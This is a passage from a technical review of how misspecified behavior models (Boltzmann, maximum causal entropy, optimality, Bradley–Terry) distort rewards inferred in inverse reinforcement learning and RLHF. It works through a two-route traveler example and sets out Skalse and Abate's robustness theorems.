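That result replaces strong log-concavity with the assumption that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behavior. The hyperbolic traveler satisfies this assumption only loosely. Her choices at the junction match those of a Boltzmann-rational traveler whose exits give a reward of 1.0, but the true reward is 1.8. Judged by the true reward, anyone choosing this way takes the worse road on more than half of their trips.

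## 2022 to 2023: which wrong models still give the right preferences

Hong and colleagues asked how much the inferred numbers change when the behavior model is slightly wrong. Someone who only wants to know which road the traveler prefers can tolerate large errors in the numbers if the ranking is right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the three standard models leave the ranking correct.

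### A definition of robustness

As before, an observer with the behavior model *f* sees the real behavior *g*(*R*\*) and infers some *R*<sub>H</sub> for which *f*(*R*<sub>H</sub>) = *g*(*R*\*). We can write *R*<sub>1</sub> ≡ *R*<sub>2</sub> when two rewards agree by the observer's chosen standard, which is either having the same optimal policies or ordering all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate call *f* robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

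1. If *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *g*(*R*<sub>2</sub>), then *R*<sub>1</sub> ≡ *R*<sub>2</sub>.
2. Every policy that *g* can produce, *f* can produce too.
3. If *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*R*<sub>2</sub>), then *R*<sub>1</sub> ≡ *R*<sub>2</sub>.
4. *f* and *g* are different.

The first condition is the important one. It requires every reward *R*<sub>1</sub> that the observer might infer to agree with the true reward *R*<sub>2</sub>, whatever *R*<sub>2</sub> is. A single true reward that leads the observer to a wrong conclusion therefore violates it.

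The second condition excludes behavior that is impossible under the observer's model, because the observer's conclusion would then depend on the algorithm. The third requires the observer to reach the right conclusion when the model is true. Without it, a model could pass by luck. Suppose the observer's model, *f*, predicts the same behavior for two rewards that favor different roads. That behavior wouldn't reveal which road a traveler prefers, but the observer would never be misled if real travelers, described by *g*, never behaved that way.

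The definition implies that a wrong model can't make up for uninformative behavior. If *g* makes two travelers with different preferences behave identically, any *f* that can explain their behavior will explain both with the same reward, and that reward can't match both travelers' preferences.

### Changing the reward in ways that don't matter

One lemma produces nearly all the results. Let *t* be any rule for changing rewards that respects the observer's standard, so that *t*(*R*) ≡ *R* for every *R*. If *f* meets the third condition, then the processes it tolerates are exactly those of the form

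$$g(R)=f(t(R)),$$

apart from *f* itself. In other words, the observer can tolerate a demonstrator who acts as the model says, but on a harmlessly altered version of her reward.

To prove this, suppose that *f* is robust to *g*. For each true reward *R*, the model can explain the behavior *g*(*R*) by some reward *t*(*R*). Then *f*(*t*(*R*)) = *g*(*R*), and *t*(*R*) ≡ *R* by the first condition. Conversely, suppose that *g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)). If an observer infers *R*<sub>H</sub>, then *f*(*R*<sub>H</sub>) = *g*(*R*\*) = *f*(*t*(*R*\*)). By the third condition, *R*<sub>H</sub> agrees with *t*(*R*\*), which agrees with *R*\*.

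To find out which errors a model tolerates, we therefore only have to list the harmless changes to the reward function and see how each affects the model's predictions. The changes that preserve the order of all policies are potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

### What a Boltzmann observer can get wrong

Shaping and redistribution have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational policy. The only other transformation that preserves the order of all policies is multiplying every reward by a positive constant *c*, which has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by *c*. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is therefore guaranteed to recover the order of all policies if the only mistake is in β, but not if there is any other mistake.

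Suppose the traveler has β = 1 and the observer assumes β = 2. She goes long on 65.0% of trips, so the observer infers that going long is 0.31 better, when it is really 0.62 better. One reward that fits gives 0.5 for going short and 0.9 at each exit, half the true values. It ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and so does every other reward that fits.

The ranking is reliable only while nothing from outside is added to the comparison. If someone puts a toll of 0.5 on the long road, the traveler should still take it, because she gains 0.62 by doing so. The observer believes she gains only 0.31 and will tell her to take the short road.

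The true β may depend on the reward in any way, as long as it is the same in every state. A traveler who concentrates harder when more is at stake overall therefore causes no problem. But in the variant where the exits give 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5, suppose the traveler has β = 1 at the junction and β = 3 at the exits. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout triples the differences between exits and infers 0.9 for the second one. The observer then values going long and taking that exit at 0.81, less than the 1 from going short, although its true value is 1.35.

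This observer still gets the best policy right, and the same is true for a much larger class of demonstrators. A Boltzmann-rational agent's most frequent actions in a state are the ones with the highest *Q*\*, so the observer always concludes that the most frequent actions are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer recovers the optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often:

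$$\arg\max_a\pi(a\mid s)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s,a)\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

For example, suppose the traveler takes a best action 80% of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly at random. She takes the long road on 90% of trips. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the exits give 3.55, almost twice the true 1.8, but still recommends the right road. The class also includes people who misjudge each action's value by a normally distributed error. Skalse and Abate think the requirement that every action have positive probability matters little in practice, since most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as a rare one.

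Observers who assume Boltzmann rationality can thus be wrong about how often people make mistakes, and about the pattern of those mistakes, and still infer the right preferences, as long as people choose the best action most often. The hyperbolic traveler, who takes the long road on only 47.5% of trips although it is better, doesn't meet this condition. Neither do many people with the systematic biases that Chan and colleagues simulated, whenever the bias makes a worse action the most common one.

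### Confusing Boltzmann rationality with maximum causal entropy

MCE agents are also outside the class, because they favor states with many options. When the three exits give 1 each, the short road is worth 1 and the long road 0.9, but an MCE traveler with α = 1 takes the long road with probability 0.709. A Boltzmann observer therefore concludes that the long road is better. With β = 1, the observer infers that each exit gives 2.10. A different β would change this number but not the conclusion, because any Boltzmann observer assumes that the road taken more often is better.

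The opposite confusion is similarly harmful. The table shows what each observer infers about the exits' reward when α = β = 1 and the other rewards are known. The long road is better if the exits give a reward of more than 1.11.

| Traveler | True reward at each exit | Trips by the long road | Boltzmann observer infers | MCE observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 1.0 | 47.5% | 1.0 | −0.10 |
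| Boltzmann-rational | 1.8 | 65.0% | 1.8 | 0.70 (wrong road) |
| MCE | 1.0 | 70.9% | 2.10 (wrong road) | 1.0 |
| MCE | 1.8 | 83.3% | 2.90 | 1.8 |

Each wrong model shifts the estimate by ln 3, or about 1.10, which changes the choice of road only if it moves the estimate across 1.11. A Boltzmann observer of an MCE traveler picks the wrong road only when the exits' true reward is between about 0.01 and 1.11.

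An MCE observer can be wrong about α and still get the order of policies right. The proof is the same as for β, since multiplying the reward by *c* has the same effect on an MCE policy as dividing α by *c*. As with β, no other mistake is guaranteed to preserve the order.

Under the weaker standard, the lemma shows that an MCE observer tolerates any demonstrator who acts like an MCE agent on an altered reward with the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe these demonstrators. The two-route problem shows why. If both roads had the same discounted reward, an MCE traveler would still take the long road on 73% of trips because of the three exits. So if she uses the exits equally, she must take the long road on more than 73% of trips before an MCE observer concludes that it is better. With thirty exits the threshold would be 96%, whereas a Boltzmann observer's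 threshold is 50% on any map.

Skalse and Abate place the robustness of the MCE model between that of the Boltzmann and optimality models. But an observer using either the MCE or the Boltzmann model can be wrong about one parameter and still infer the right order of policies. Both models can also identify the optimal policies for a wide range of demonstrators. The Boltzmann model has the practical advantage that its range is easier to recognize and includes anyone whose usual choice is the best one. This doesn't help an observer whose demonstrator cares about keeping options open.

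### Why the tolerated error is in the noise

The two noisy models tolerate the same kind of mistake, and in their longer treatment Skalse and Abate argue that this is no coincidence. If a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward but don't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, the model must predict the same behavior for every reward. Multiplying any reward by smaller and smaller positive numbers brings it toward zero without changing the prediction, so by continuity the prediction must equal the one for the zero reward.

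A useful continuous model must therefore respond to the scale of the reward, at least for some rewards. Scale doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies, so a mistake that changes only the inferred scale is harmless by that standard. In the Boltzmann and MCE models, a mistake in β or α changes only the inferred scale. Skalse and Abate expect many other models to have a noise parameter that works the same way.

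### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

By the same definition, an observer who assumes optimality has no room for error about how behavior is produced. Two rewards produce the same set of optimal actions in every state exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Any change *t* that preserves the optimal policies therefore doesn't change the model's prediction, so *f*(*t*(*R*)) = *f*(*R*). This means the only process the lemma allows is *f* itself. The Boltzmann model has room for error because its predictions also depend on details that don't matter by the chosen standard, such as how much worse the second-best action is.

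The optimality model can't meet the stronger standard even when it is true. In the two-route problem, an optimal traveler may use either road or both, and any one, two or three of the exits, which makes 3 × 7 = 21 possible patterns of behavior. There are infinitely many ways to order all the policies, so 21 patterns can't distinguish them all.

How much this weakens the optimality assumption depends on how the observer reads the record. Skalse and Abate ignore how often a demonstrator takes each action, so a single short trip makes the two roads look equally good. An observer who instead took the most frequent action in each state to be optimal, and the rest to be mistakes, would recover the optimal policies from every demonstrator that a Boltzmann observer tolerates. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against treating every recorded action as optimal, but a weaker one against assuming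 that people usually choose well.

The definition also covers every possible reward, including ones that may never occur. Shah and colleagues found that assuming optimality worked well for most of their biased demonstrators whose moves had no noise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which implies only that for each of those demonstrators, at least one reward would lead the observer to a wrong conclusion, not that such rewards are common.

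Skalse and Abate considered limiting the definition to a set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in this set with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm picks a reward from the set whenever one fits, then robustness within the set guarantees a right answer with at least that probability. For example, an observer who expects the reward to be zero in most cases, and whose algorithm prefers such rewards, can ignore all other rewards. But this relaxes the requirements less than it may seem to. When the model also meets the third condition for all rewards, any demonstrator it is robust to within the set must behave, for every reward in the set, like a demonstrator it is robust to in general.

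### The limits of an all-or-nothing test

When the exits give 1, the Boltzmann observer who misreads an MCE traveler sends her down a road worth 0.9 instead of 1. Under the definition, this loss of 0.1 per trip counts the same as a mistake that loses her everything.

The test also counts some harmless mistakes as failures. Suppose the traveler uses the first of three equally good exits slightly more often than the others, out of habit. A Boltzmann observer infers that the first exit is the best. The inferred set of optimal policies then differs from the true set, so the model fails the test, even though every policy in the inferred set is optimal. Exact ties are probably rare in human preferences, but near-ties are common, and a small habit can reverse the inferred order of two nearly tied options even though choosing the worse one loses almost no reward.

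Skalse and Abate also define a graded test, which requires only that the distance between the inferred and true rewards be at most some ε. Under this test, a wrong model can do better than the true one, which is impossible under the all-or-nothing test. Suppose that travelers whose exits give 1 behave identically to travelers whose exits give 3. An observer with the true model may infer 1 when the truth is 3, an error of 2. An observer whose wrong model attributes the same behavior to exits that give 2 is never off by more than 1. A wrong model can at most halve the guaranteed error, because if it guarantees an error of at most ε, the true model guarantees at most 2ε.

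If the distance reflects how differently two rewards rank policies, rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart. Under the graded test, the optimality model is therefore still not robust to any misspecification when ε is below a certain threshold.

A graded test matters most for the discount factor and the transition function. The condition for Boltzmann observers compares the demonstrator's choices with *Q*\*, which depends on both, so a demonstrator with a different discount factor or different beliefs about the environment may fall outside the class. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to any error in either one, except that the discount factor doesn't matter if actions don't affect what happens next. They found the result for the discount factor quite surprising, because researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly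 correct value to give a nearly correct ranking, but left that question for later work.

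## 2024: how far a slightly wrong discount factor or world model can mislead

Skalse and Abate returned to that question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They found, contrary to their expectations, that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition function, however small, leaves the observer with no useful guarantee about the inferred reward. To prove this they needed a graded measure of error, so they used a distance that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) had designed for comparing rewards in *STARC*.

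### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The distance between two rewards should be small exactly when acting on one instead of the other can do little harm. Differences due only to potential shaping, next-state redistribution or positive scaling do no harm, so the calculation first removes them.

1. Of all the rewards that differ from *R* only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squared values. Call it *c*(*R*).
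2. Divide *c*(*R*) by its length, ‖*c*(*R*)‖, to get *s*(*R*). If *c*(*R*) is zero, leave it alone.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert.$$

The table applies the first two steps to three rewards for the traveler, with γ = 0.9 and the reward after the trip held at 0. Each cell lists the rewards for going short, for going long and for each exit.

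| Reward | As given | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 1.8 | −0.273, 0.273, 0.082 | −0.664, 0.664, 0.199 |
| Moved | 1, 1.62, 0 | −0.273, 0.273, 0.082 | −0.664, 0.664, 0.199 |
| Exits of 1.0 | 1, 0, 1.0 | 0.044, −0.044, −0.013 | 0.664, −0.664, −0.199 |

The original and moved rewards are at distance 0, since they rank all policies the same way. The original reward and the one with exits of 1.0 are at distance 1, the largest possible, because they rank all policies in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

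The distance can take intermediate values when the exits can have different rewards. If the true exits give 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8 and the observer infers 1.85, 1.8 and 1.8, the distance is about 0.05, so a slight habit no longer counts as a total failure. If the true exits give 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5 and the observer swaps the last two, the distance is 0.73, although both rewards have the same optimal policy. The observer would then approve of a traveler changing from the second exit to the third. That change would leave her 0.9 worse off, and the gap between her best and worst policies is only 1.17.

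Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance limits such losses from above. Suppose the inferred reward *R*<sub>2</sub> ranks policy π<sub>2</sub> at least as high as π<sub>1</sub>. Then switching from π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>2</sub> costs, by the true reward *R*<sub>1</sub>, at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where the constant *U* depends on the environment but not on the rewards. To see why, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the policies' discounted transition counts, on which returns depend linearly, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standardized rewards. The inferred reward's preference for π<sub>2</sub> means that $s_2\cdot(x_1-x_2)\le 0$. Therefore

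$$s_1\cdot(x_1-x_2)\le(s_1-s_2)\cdot(x_1-x_2)\le 2\,d(R_1,R_2)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

Because of discounting, the counts can differ by at most a fixed amount, so the standardized loss is at most a constant times *d*. Undoing the normalization multiplies the loss by the length of *c*(*R*<sub>1</sub>), which is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst policies.

The worst-case loss also has a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. If two standardized rewards point in different directions, switching between some pair of policies lowers the true reward but not the inferred one. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

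Earlier distances lack this property. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and coauthors proposed in 2020, removes shaping but not redistribution, so two rewards that no agent in the environment would treat differently can be almost the maximum EPIC distance apart. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation of 0.856 between their distance and the regret from optimizing the wrong reward, versus 0.778 for EPIC. Their distance is less accurate when estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two rewards whose true distance was 0, although their method still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order.

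### Why no guarantee is better than 0.5

Skalse and Abate used this distance to extend their lemma about harmless changes to the graded test. A Boltzmann or MCE observer is never wrong by more than ε exactly when the demonstrator acts as the observer's model predicts for an altered reward at most ε from her own. In addition to harmless changes, the alteration can include a shift of up to about 2ε times the length of *c*(*R*). At ε = 0.1, that is about a fifth of the length of the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies.

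A slightly wrong discount factor is enough to fail this test badly. If the observer assumes γ<sub>1</sub> and the demonstrator has a different γ<sub>2</sub>, no error limit below 0.5 holds for all rewards, however small the gap. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A second theorem gives the same result for any difference between the assumed and actual transition functions.

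Skalse and Abate call 0.5 a very large distance, which they say means nearly orthogonal rewards. By their formula, however, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A guarantee of 0.5 is still bad, because an observer who never watched the demonstrator could report that the demonstrator was indifferent between all policies and never be wrong by more than 0.5.

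One pair of rewards is enough for the proof. The first gives 90 for going long, −100 for each exit and 0 for going short. With a discount factor of 0.90, going long is worth 90 − 90 = 0, so a traveler with this reward doesn't care which road she takes. The second reward reverses every sign, which leaves her equally indifferent, so she behaves the same way under both. With a discount factor of 0.91, going long is worth −1 under the first reward and +1 under the second. The two rewards then rank all policies in opposite orders and are at distance 1, so any reward the observer infers from the shared behavior is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

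In that argument, the rewards are judged by a discount factor other than the traveler's. Suppose instead that the observer assumes 0.91 and someone judges the result by the traveler's own 0.90. A similar pair, gaining 91 for going long and losing 100 at the exits, cancels out at 0.91, so the observer can add any multiple of it to a reward that fits the traveler's behavior without spoiling the fit. At 0.90 the pair adds 1 to the value of going long, and a large enough multiple of it, positive or negative, outweighs everything else in the reward.

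For the transition function, the pair comes from redistribution, as with the bonus for finding the long road open and the canceling penalty for finding it closed. This works however small the difference between the assumed and actual probabilities is, because larger bonuses and penalties can make up for it.

### Two travelers with misjudged patience

The proofs allow the observer to choose any reward that fits. The traveler can also mislead an observer who knows the rewards for both roads and has to infer only those for the exits.

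Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but has a discount factor of 0.5. Going long is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 to her, so she does it on 47.5% of trips. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that each exit gives 1.0. At that discount factor, going long is worth 1.62 under the true reward but 0.9 under the inferred one, less than the 1 from going short. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

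If a discount factor of 0.5 reflects how much she really cares about later rewards, this does not harm her, because the short road is better for her and the observer recommends it, though for the wrong reason. It harms her when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor, for example to advise her on the assumption that her impatience is a weakness she would like to overcome.

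A gap of 0.4 is large, but a much smaller one is enough to mislead the observer if going long has a large penalty and a slightly larger reward. In the table, the traveler's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. From row to row, the penalty for going long and the reward at the exits rise together, so that the true value of going long stays at 1.62 and she still does it on 65% of trips.

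| Cost of going long | True reward at each exit | Inferred reward at each exit | Inferred value of going long, at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 11.67 | 1.50 |
| 45 | 51.8 | 51.23 | 1.11 |
| 90 | 101.8 | 100.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the inferred reward is only about 1% too low, but it reverses the ranking of the two roads. The error of 1.12 at the exits lowers the value of going long by 1.01, which is more than its 0.62 advantage over going short. The reversal happens once the cost exceeds about 55.

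An observer who kept using 0.91 would still recommend the long road. If someone then measured her patience, corrected the discount factor to 0.90 and left the inferred reward as it was, the recommendation would switch to the short road, and she would lose 0.62 per trip. An inferred reward depends on the discount factor used to infer it, so correcting one without the other can make a right recommendation wrong.

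### Discounting that is not exponential

An observer may be wrong about the form of people's discounting as well as its rate. In a separate 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate asked what behavior reveals when the observer knows exactly how a non-exponential discounter weighs later rewards. In their gym example, joining gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefits give 30 one step after that. To a hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

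Her choice depends on how she handles this change of mind. A naive agent joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who keeps to the preferences she had at the start, so she joins and exercises. These three ways of being optimal coincide when discounting is exponential, the only form under which preferences never reverse in this way.

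They built a noisy version of each agent by replacing *Q*\* in the Boltzmann formula with that agent's own action values. For tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, an observer can identify the reward from naive or sophisticated behavior up to a modified form of potential shaping. Each state's action values can still shift by any amount that is the same for every action, but no simple formula gives the new rewards, so the observer has to calculate them backward from the end of the task.

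The modified shaping cancels out only for the discounting that produced the behavior. In almost every such environment, every reward can be swapped for another that produces the same hyperbolic behavior but different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. For example, a hyperbolic traveler with *k* = 1 halves rewards at the exits, so she behaves the same whether the exits give 1.8 and the road gives nothing, or the road gives 0.9 and the exits give nothing. At a constant discount factor of 0.9, the long road is worth 1.62 in the first case, where it is the better choice, and 0.9 in the second, where it is the worse one, so even someone who knew her bias perfectly couldn't tell from her behavior which road she would take without it.

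With *k* = 1/9, she would weight a reward one step away by 0.9, so the two-route problem, where the exits are only one step away, could not reveal the difference. Skalse and Abate show that some environment does reveal it if the two forms of discounting differ at any delay possible with the given number of states. They left for later work the case where the observer also has the wrong discount function.

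### Small errors in the observed policy

Skalse and Abate proved that keeping a model's predictions close to real behavior, whatever causes the remaining gap, guarantees a small error in the inferred reward only if the model predicts distinct behavior for distant rewards. Suppose two rewards are more than ε apart, but the model predicts policies for them that are within δ of each other. A demonstrator who behaves under each reward as the model predicts for the other always stays within δ of the model's predictions, yet the observer's error exceeds ε.

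No model whose predictions vary continuously with the reward meets this requirement, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational travelers have exits of 1.12 and 1.10, with everything else as before. With β = 1, the first goes long on 50.2% of trips and the second on 49.75%. Their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so an error of less than half a percentage point in the frequencies can produce an error of 1 in the reward. Too few recorded trips can cause such an error even when the behavior model is right, since the typical sampling error after 100 trips is about 5 percentage points.

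This theorem is weaker evidence against inference from behavior than it may seem. Its proof shrinks a reward and its negative toward zero until a continuous model predicts almost the same behavior for both. With a reward that small, the demonstrator loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong action. The theorem is therefore compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound on the absolute error.

Skalse and Abate explain in an appendix that ruling out rewards with small numbers doesn't restore the guarantee. Potential shaping can add large values that cancel out, so a reward of any overall size can still leave little difference in value between the best and worst policies. The exits of 1.12 and 1.10 are an example, since neither reward is close to zero.

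Limiting the stakes themselves works better. If the observer knows that the two roads differ in value by at least 0.1, but not which is better, a Boltzmann-rational traveler with β = 1 takes the long road on at least 52.5% or at most 47.5% of trips. Her frequencies would have to be off by 5 percentage points to reverse the ranking. More generally, if the length of *c*(*R*) has both a lower and an upper limit, sufficiently small errors in a Boltzmann or MCE policy guarantee a small STARC distance. The upper limit matters because an agent with enormous stakes almost never takes its worse options, so its behavior reveals little about how those options compare.

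### How likely the bad cases are

These results all describe the worst case. In an appendix to their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate consider whether the failures come from rewards that nobody has. They accept that this could be true of the theorem about small errors in the policy, but reject it for the discount factor and the transition function, because in those cases every true reward, however ordinary, has some compatible reward far from it.

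For an ordinary reward, though, the observer still has to infer the distant one. Skalse and Abate show that this problem can disappear if the true reward belongs to a restricted set and the algorithm chooses only from that set. If rewards can't depend on the next state, for example, no two of them differ by redistribution, and the proof about transition functions no longer applies. If each reward function rewards only a single transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping, and the proof about discount factors no longer applies either. These restrictions help only if they are true of the demonstrator, and the second rarely would be, since few people want just one thing.

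In the first row of the discounting table, the observer works under a correct restriction, knowing that the road itself carries no penalty. If the observer then evaluates the inferred rewards at the traveler's own discount factor of 0.90, no assumed discount factor reverses the ranking. Even an observer who assumes no discounting infers exits of 1.62, which make going long worth 1.46, still more than 1.

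However, costs and benefits often nearly cancel. Someone who pays 90 for an investment that returns 101.8 a year later is in the same position as the traveler in the last row, and people make such choices whenever a return is close to the least they would accept. Long delays cause errors even without a large cost. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.98 works toward a reward 50 steps away. She gives it a weight of 0.364, while an observer who assumes 0.99 expects a weight of 0.605 and infers a reward 40% too small.

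In practice the error may well exceed 0.01, since Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely. The simulations by Chan and colleagues are more encouraging, because a roughly right model often avoided most of the damage. But their 64 candidate rewards left out most of the nearly canceling rewards on which the theorems depend.

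## 2022 to 2026: the same assumptions in rewards learned from human comparisons

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human choices, but they usually collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It also needs a behavior model, usually Boltzmann rationality with two options.

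### The Bradley–Terry rule

If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the probability that a rater prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub>:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\beta r(x,y_1)}+e^{\beta r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way of training reward models is based on this rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the rule as a binary logit, the formula Rust used to model the decision to keep or replace an engine.

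Suppose a rater compares two recorded trips, one by the short road with a return of 1 and one by the long road with a return of 1.62. With β = 1, she prefers the long trip 65.0% of the time, as often as the Boltzmann-rational traveler takes the long road. The number of exits doesn't affect this rate, because she compares two particular trips. Showing her both trips also avoids the problem that a demonstrator may not have noticed every option.

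### What comparisons identify

As in Hotz and Miller's method, the log odds of a choice give a difference in value, here β times the difference in reward between the two responses. With unlimited data, the observer therefore learns β times the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant *c*(*x*) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities, and the constant can differ between prompts. It corresponds to the one number per state that couldn't be recovered in Rust's model, since a prompt is a state in which the language model acts once. If one response scores 5 and a response to a different prompt scores 3, the scores alone don't show which is better.

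The missing constants don't affect what the language model learns to do. Developers usually penalize it for moving away from a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, the model's behavior before this training. With a common form of the penalty and a weight λ, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

and a constant for each prompt cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. The scale does matter, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that the scale stops mattering too if the developer fixes how far the policy may move and adjusts λ to match.

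For tasks with several steps, raters may compare whole sequences of states. Skalse and colleagues proved that if β is known and every pair of sequences is compared, Boltzmann-rational choices identify the return of each sequence up to one additive constant. These returns are enough to find the optimal policy, but not always the reward function. Each of the traveler's two trips has the same return under the original rewards as under the moved ones, so comparisons of whole trips can't distinguish the two sets of rewards.

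### A wrong β

If β is the same for every comparison and the observer has unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as with sequential behavior. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens with little data from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. To estimate β for each kind of feedback, they simulated people pursuing four known rewards, collected five responses for each reward, and chose the β that made the responses most probable. When the simulated people were very noisy, this estimate worked much better than the common default of 1 and about as well as the true β.

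Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worse by *d*, an observer who assumes β̂ gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta d}$ under the true reward, so the true reward loses support exponentially as β̂ rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β̂ is, so a low value mostly makes the observer less confident.

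An observer who combines several kinds of feedback can get the ranking wrong even with unlimited data. If people steer a robot badly but compare paths well, assuming the same β for both scales the reward differences inferred from each by a different factor. Ghosal and colleagues tested a case like this with seven people, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations and did not worsen those learned from comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

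Fitting β also partly compensated for simulated short-sightedness, but not for optimism. The best β for an optimistic person varied with the reward, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to unknown ones. When a short-sighted person's discount factor was 0.1, nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behavior equally well, and a better β couldn't separate them.

### A wrong curve, and raters who disagree

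The Bradley–Terry rule also assumes a particular curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. Suppose three responses have rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and raters follow the rule with β = 1 except that they flip a coin on 10% of comparisons. They prefer the first response to the second 70.8% of the time and the second to the third 90.7% of the time. An observer who sees only these two comparisons and assumes that raters always follow the rule infers rewards of 3.17, 2.28 and 0.

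The inferred rewards still rank the responses correctly, but they rank some policies incorrectly. A policy that gives the first response 73% of the time and the third 27% of the time has a true value of 2.92, which is less than the value of always giving the second. Under the inferred rewards, its value is 2.31, which is more than the 2.28 for always giving the second.

Kallus avoids this error by learning a policy without assuming a particular curve. The method assumes only that a larger reward difference never makes the better response less likely to win. It needs sufficiently varied comparisons among at least three responses, because it relies on the reward difference between the first and third being the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third. In the example, raters would prefer the first response to the third 93.4% of the time. Under the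 Bradley–Terry rule, that implies a difference of 2.65, but the differences implied by the other two comparisons add up to 3.17.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses raters who prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No reward function can rank the three responses that way. The review also reports a proof that comparisons between pairs can't reveal what types of raters are in a mixed group, and that finding out requires rankings of three or more responses.

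Combining the raters into one reward function can then favor the wrong response. Suppose 60% of raters value response A over B by 2, and 40% value B over A by 4. With β = 1, raters choose A in about 54% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A. But if both groups' rewards are on the same scale, B has the higher average reward. The strong preferences count for too little because a rater who is almost certain to choose B can hardly become more likely to choose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares standard reward learning to a hidden social welfare function, since reward learning settles such conflicts without anyone having chosen how.

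Limits on the rewards an algorithm can represent may also reverse the ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy can make the first more likely only by making the second less likely. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each other pair, DPO ranked the best response last. With ten comparisons for each pair, it raised the average reward instead.

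### Raters who judge decisions instead of outcomes

When raters compare short segments of a longer task, observers usually assume that they add up the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding toward a wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. They propose that raters instead compare regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available:

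$$\text{regret}(\text{segment})=\sum_t\big[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

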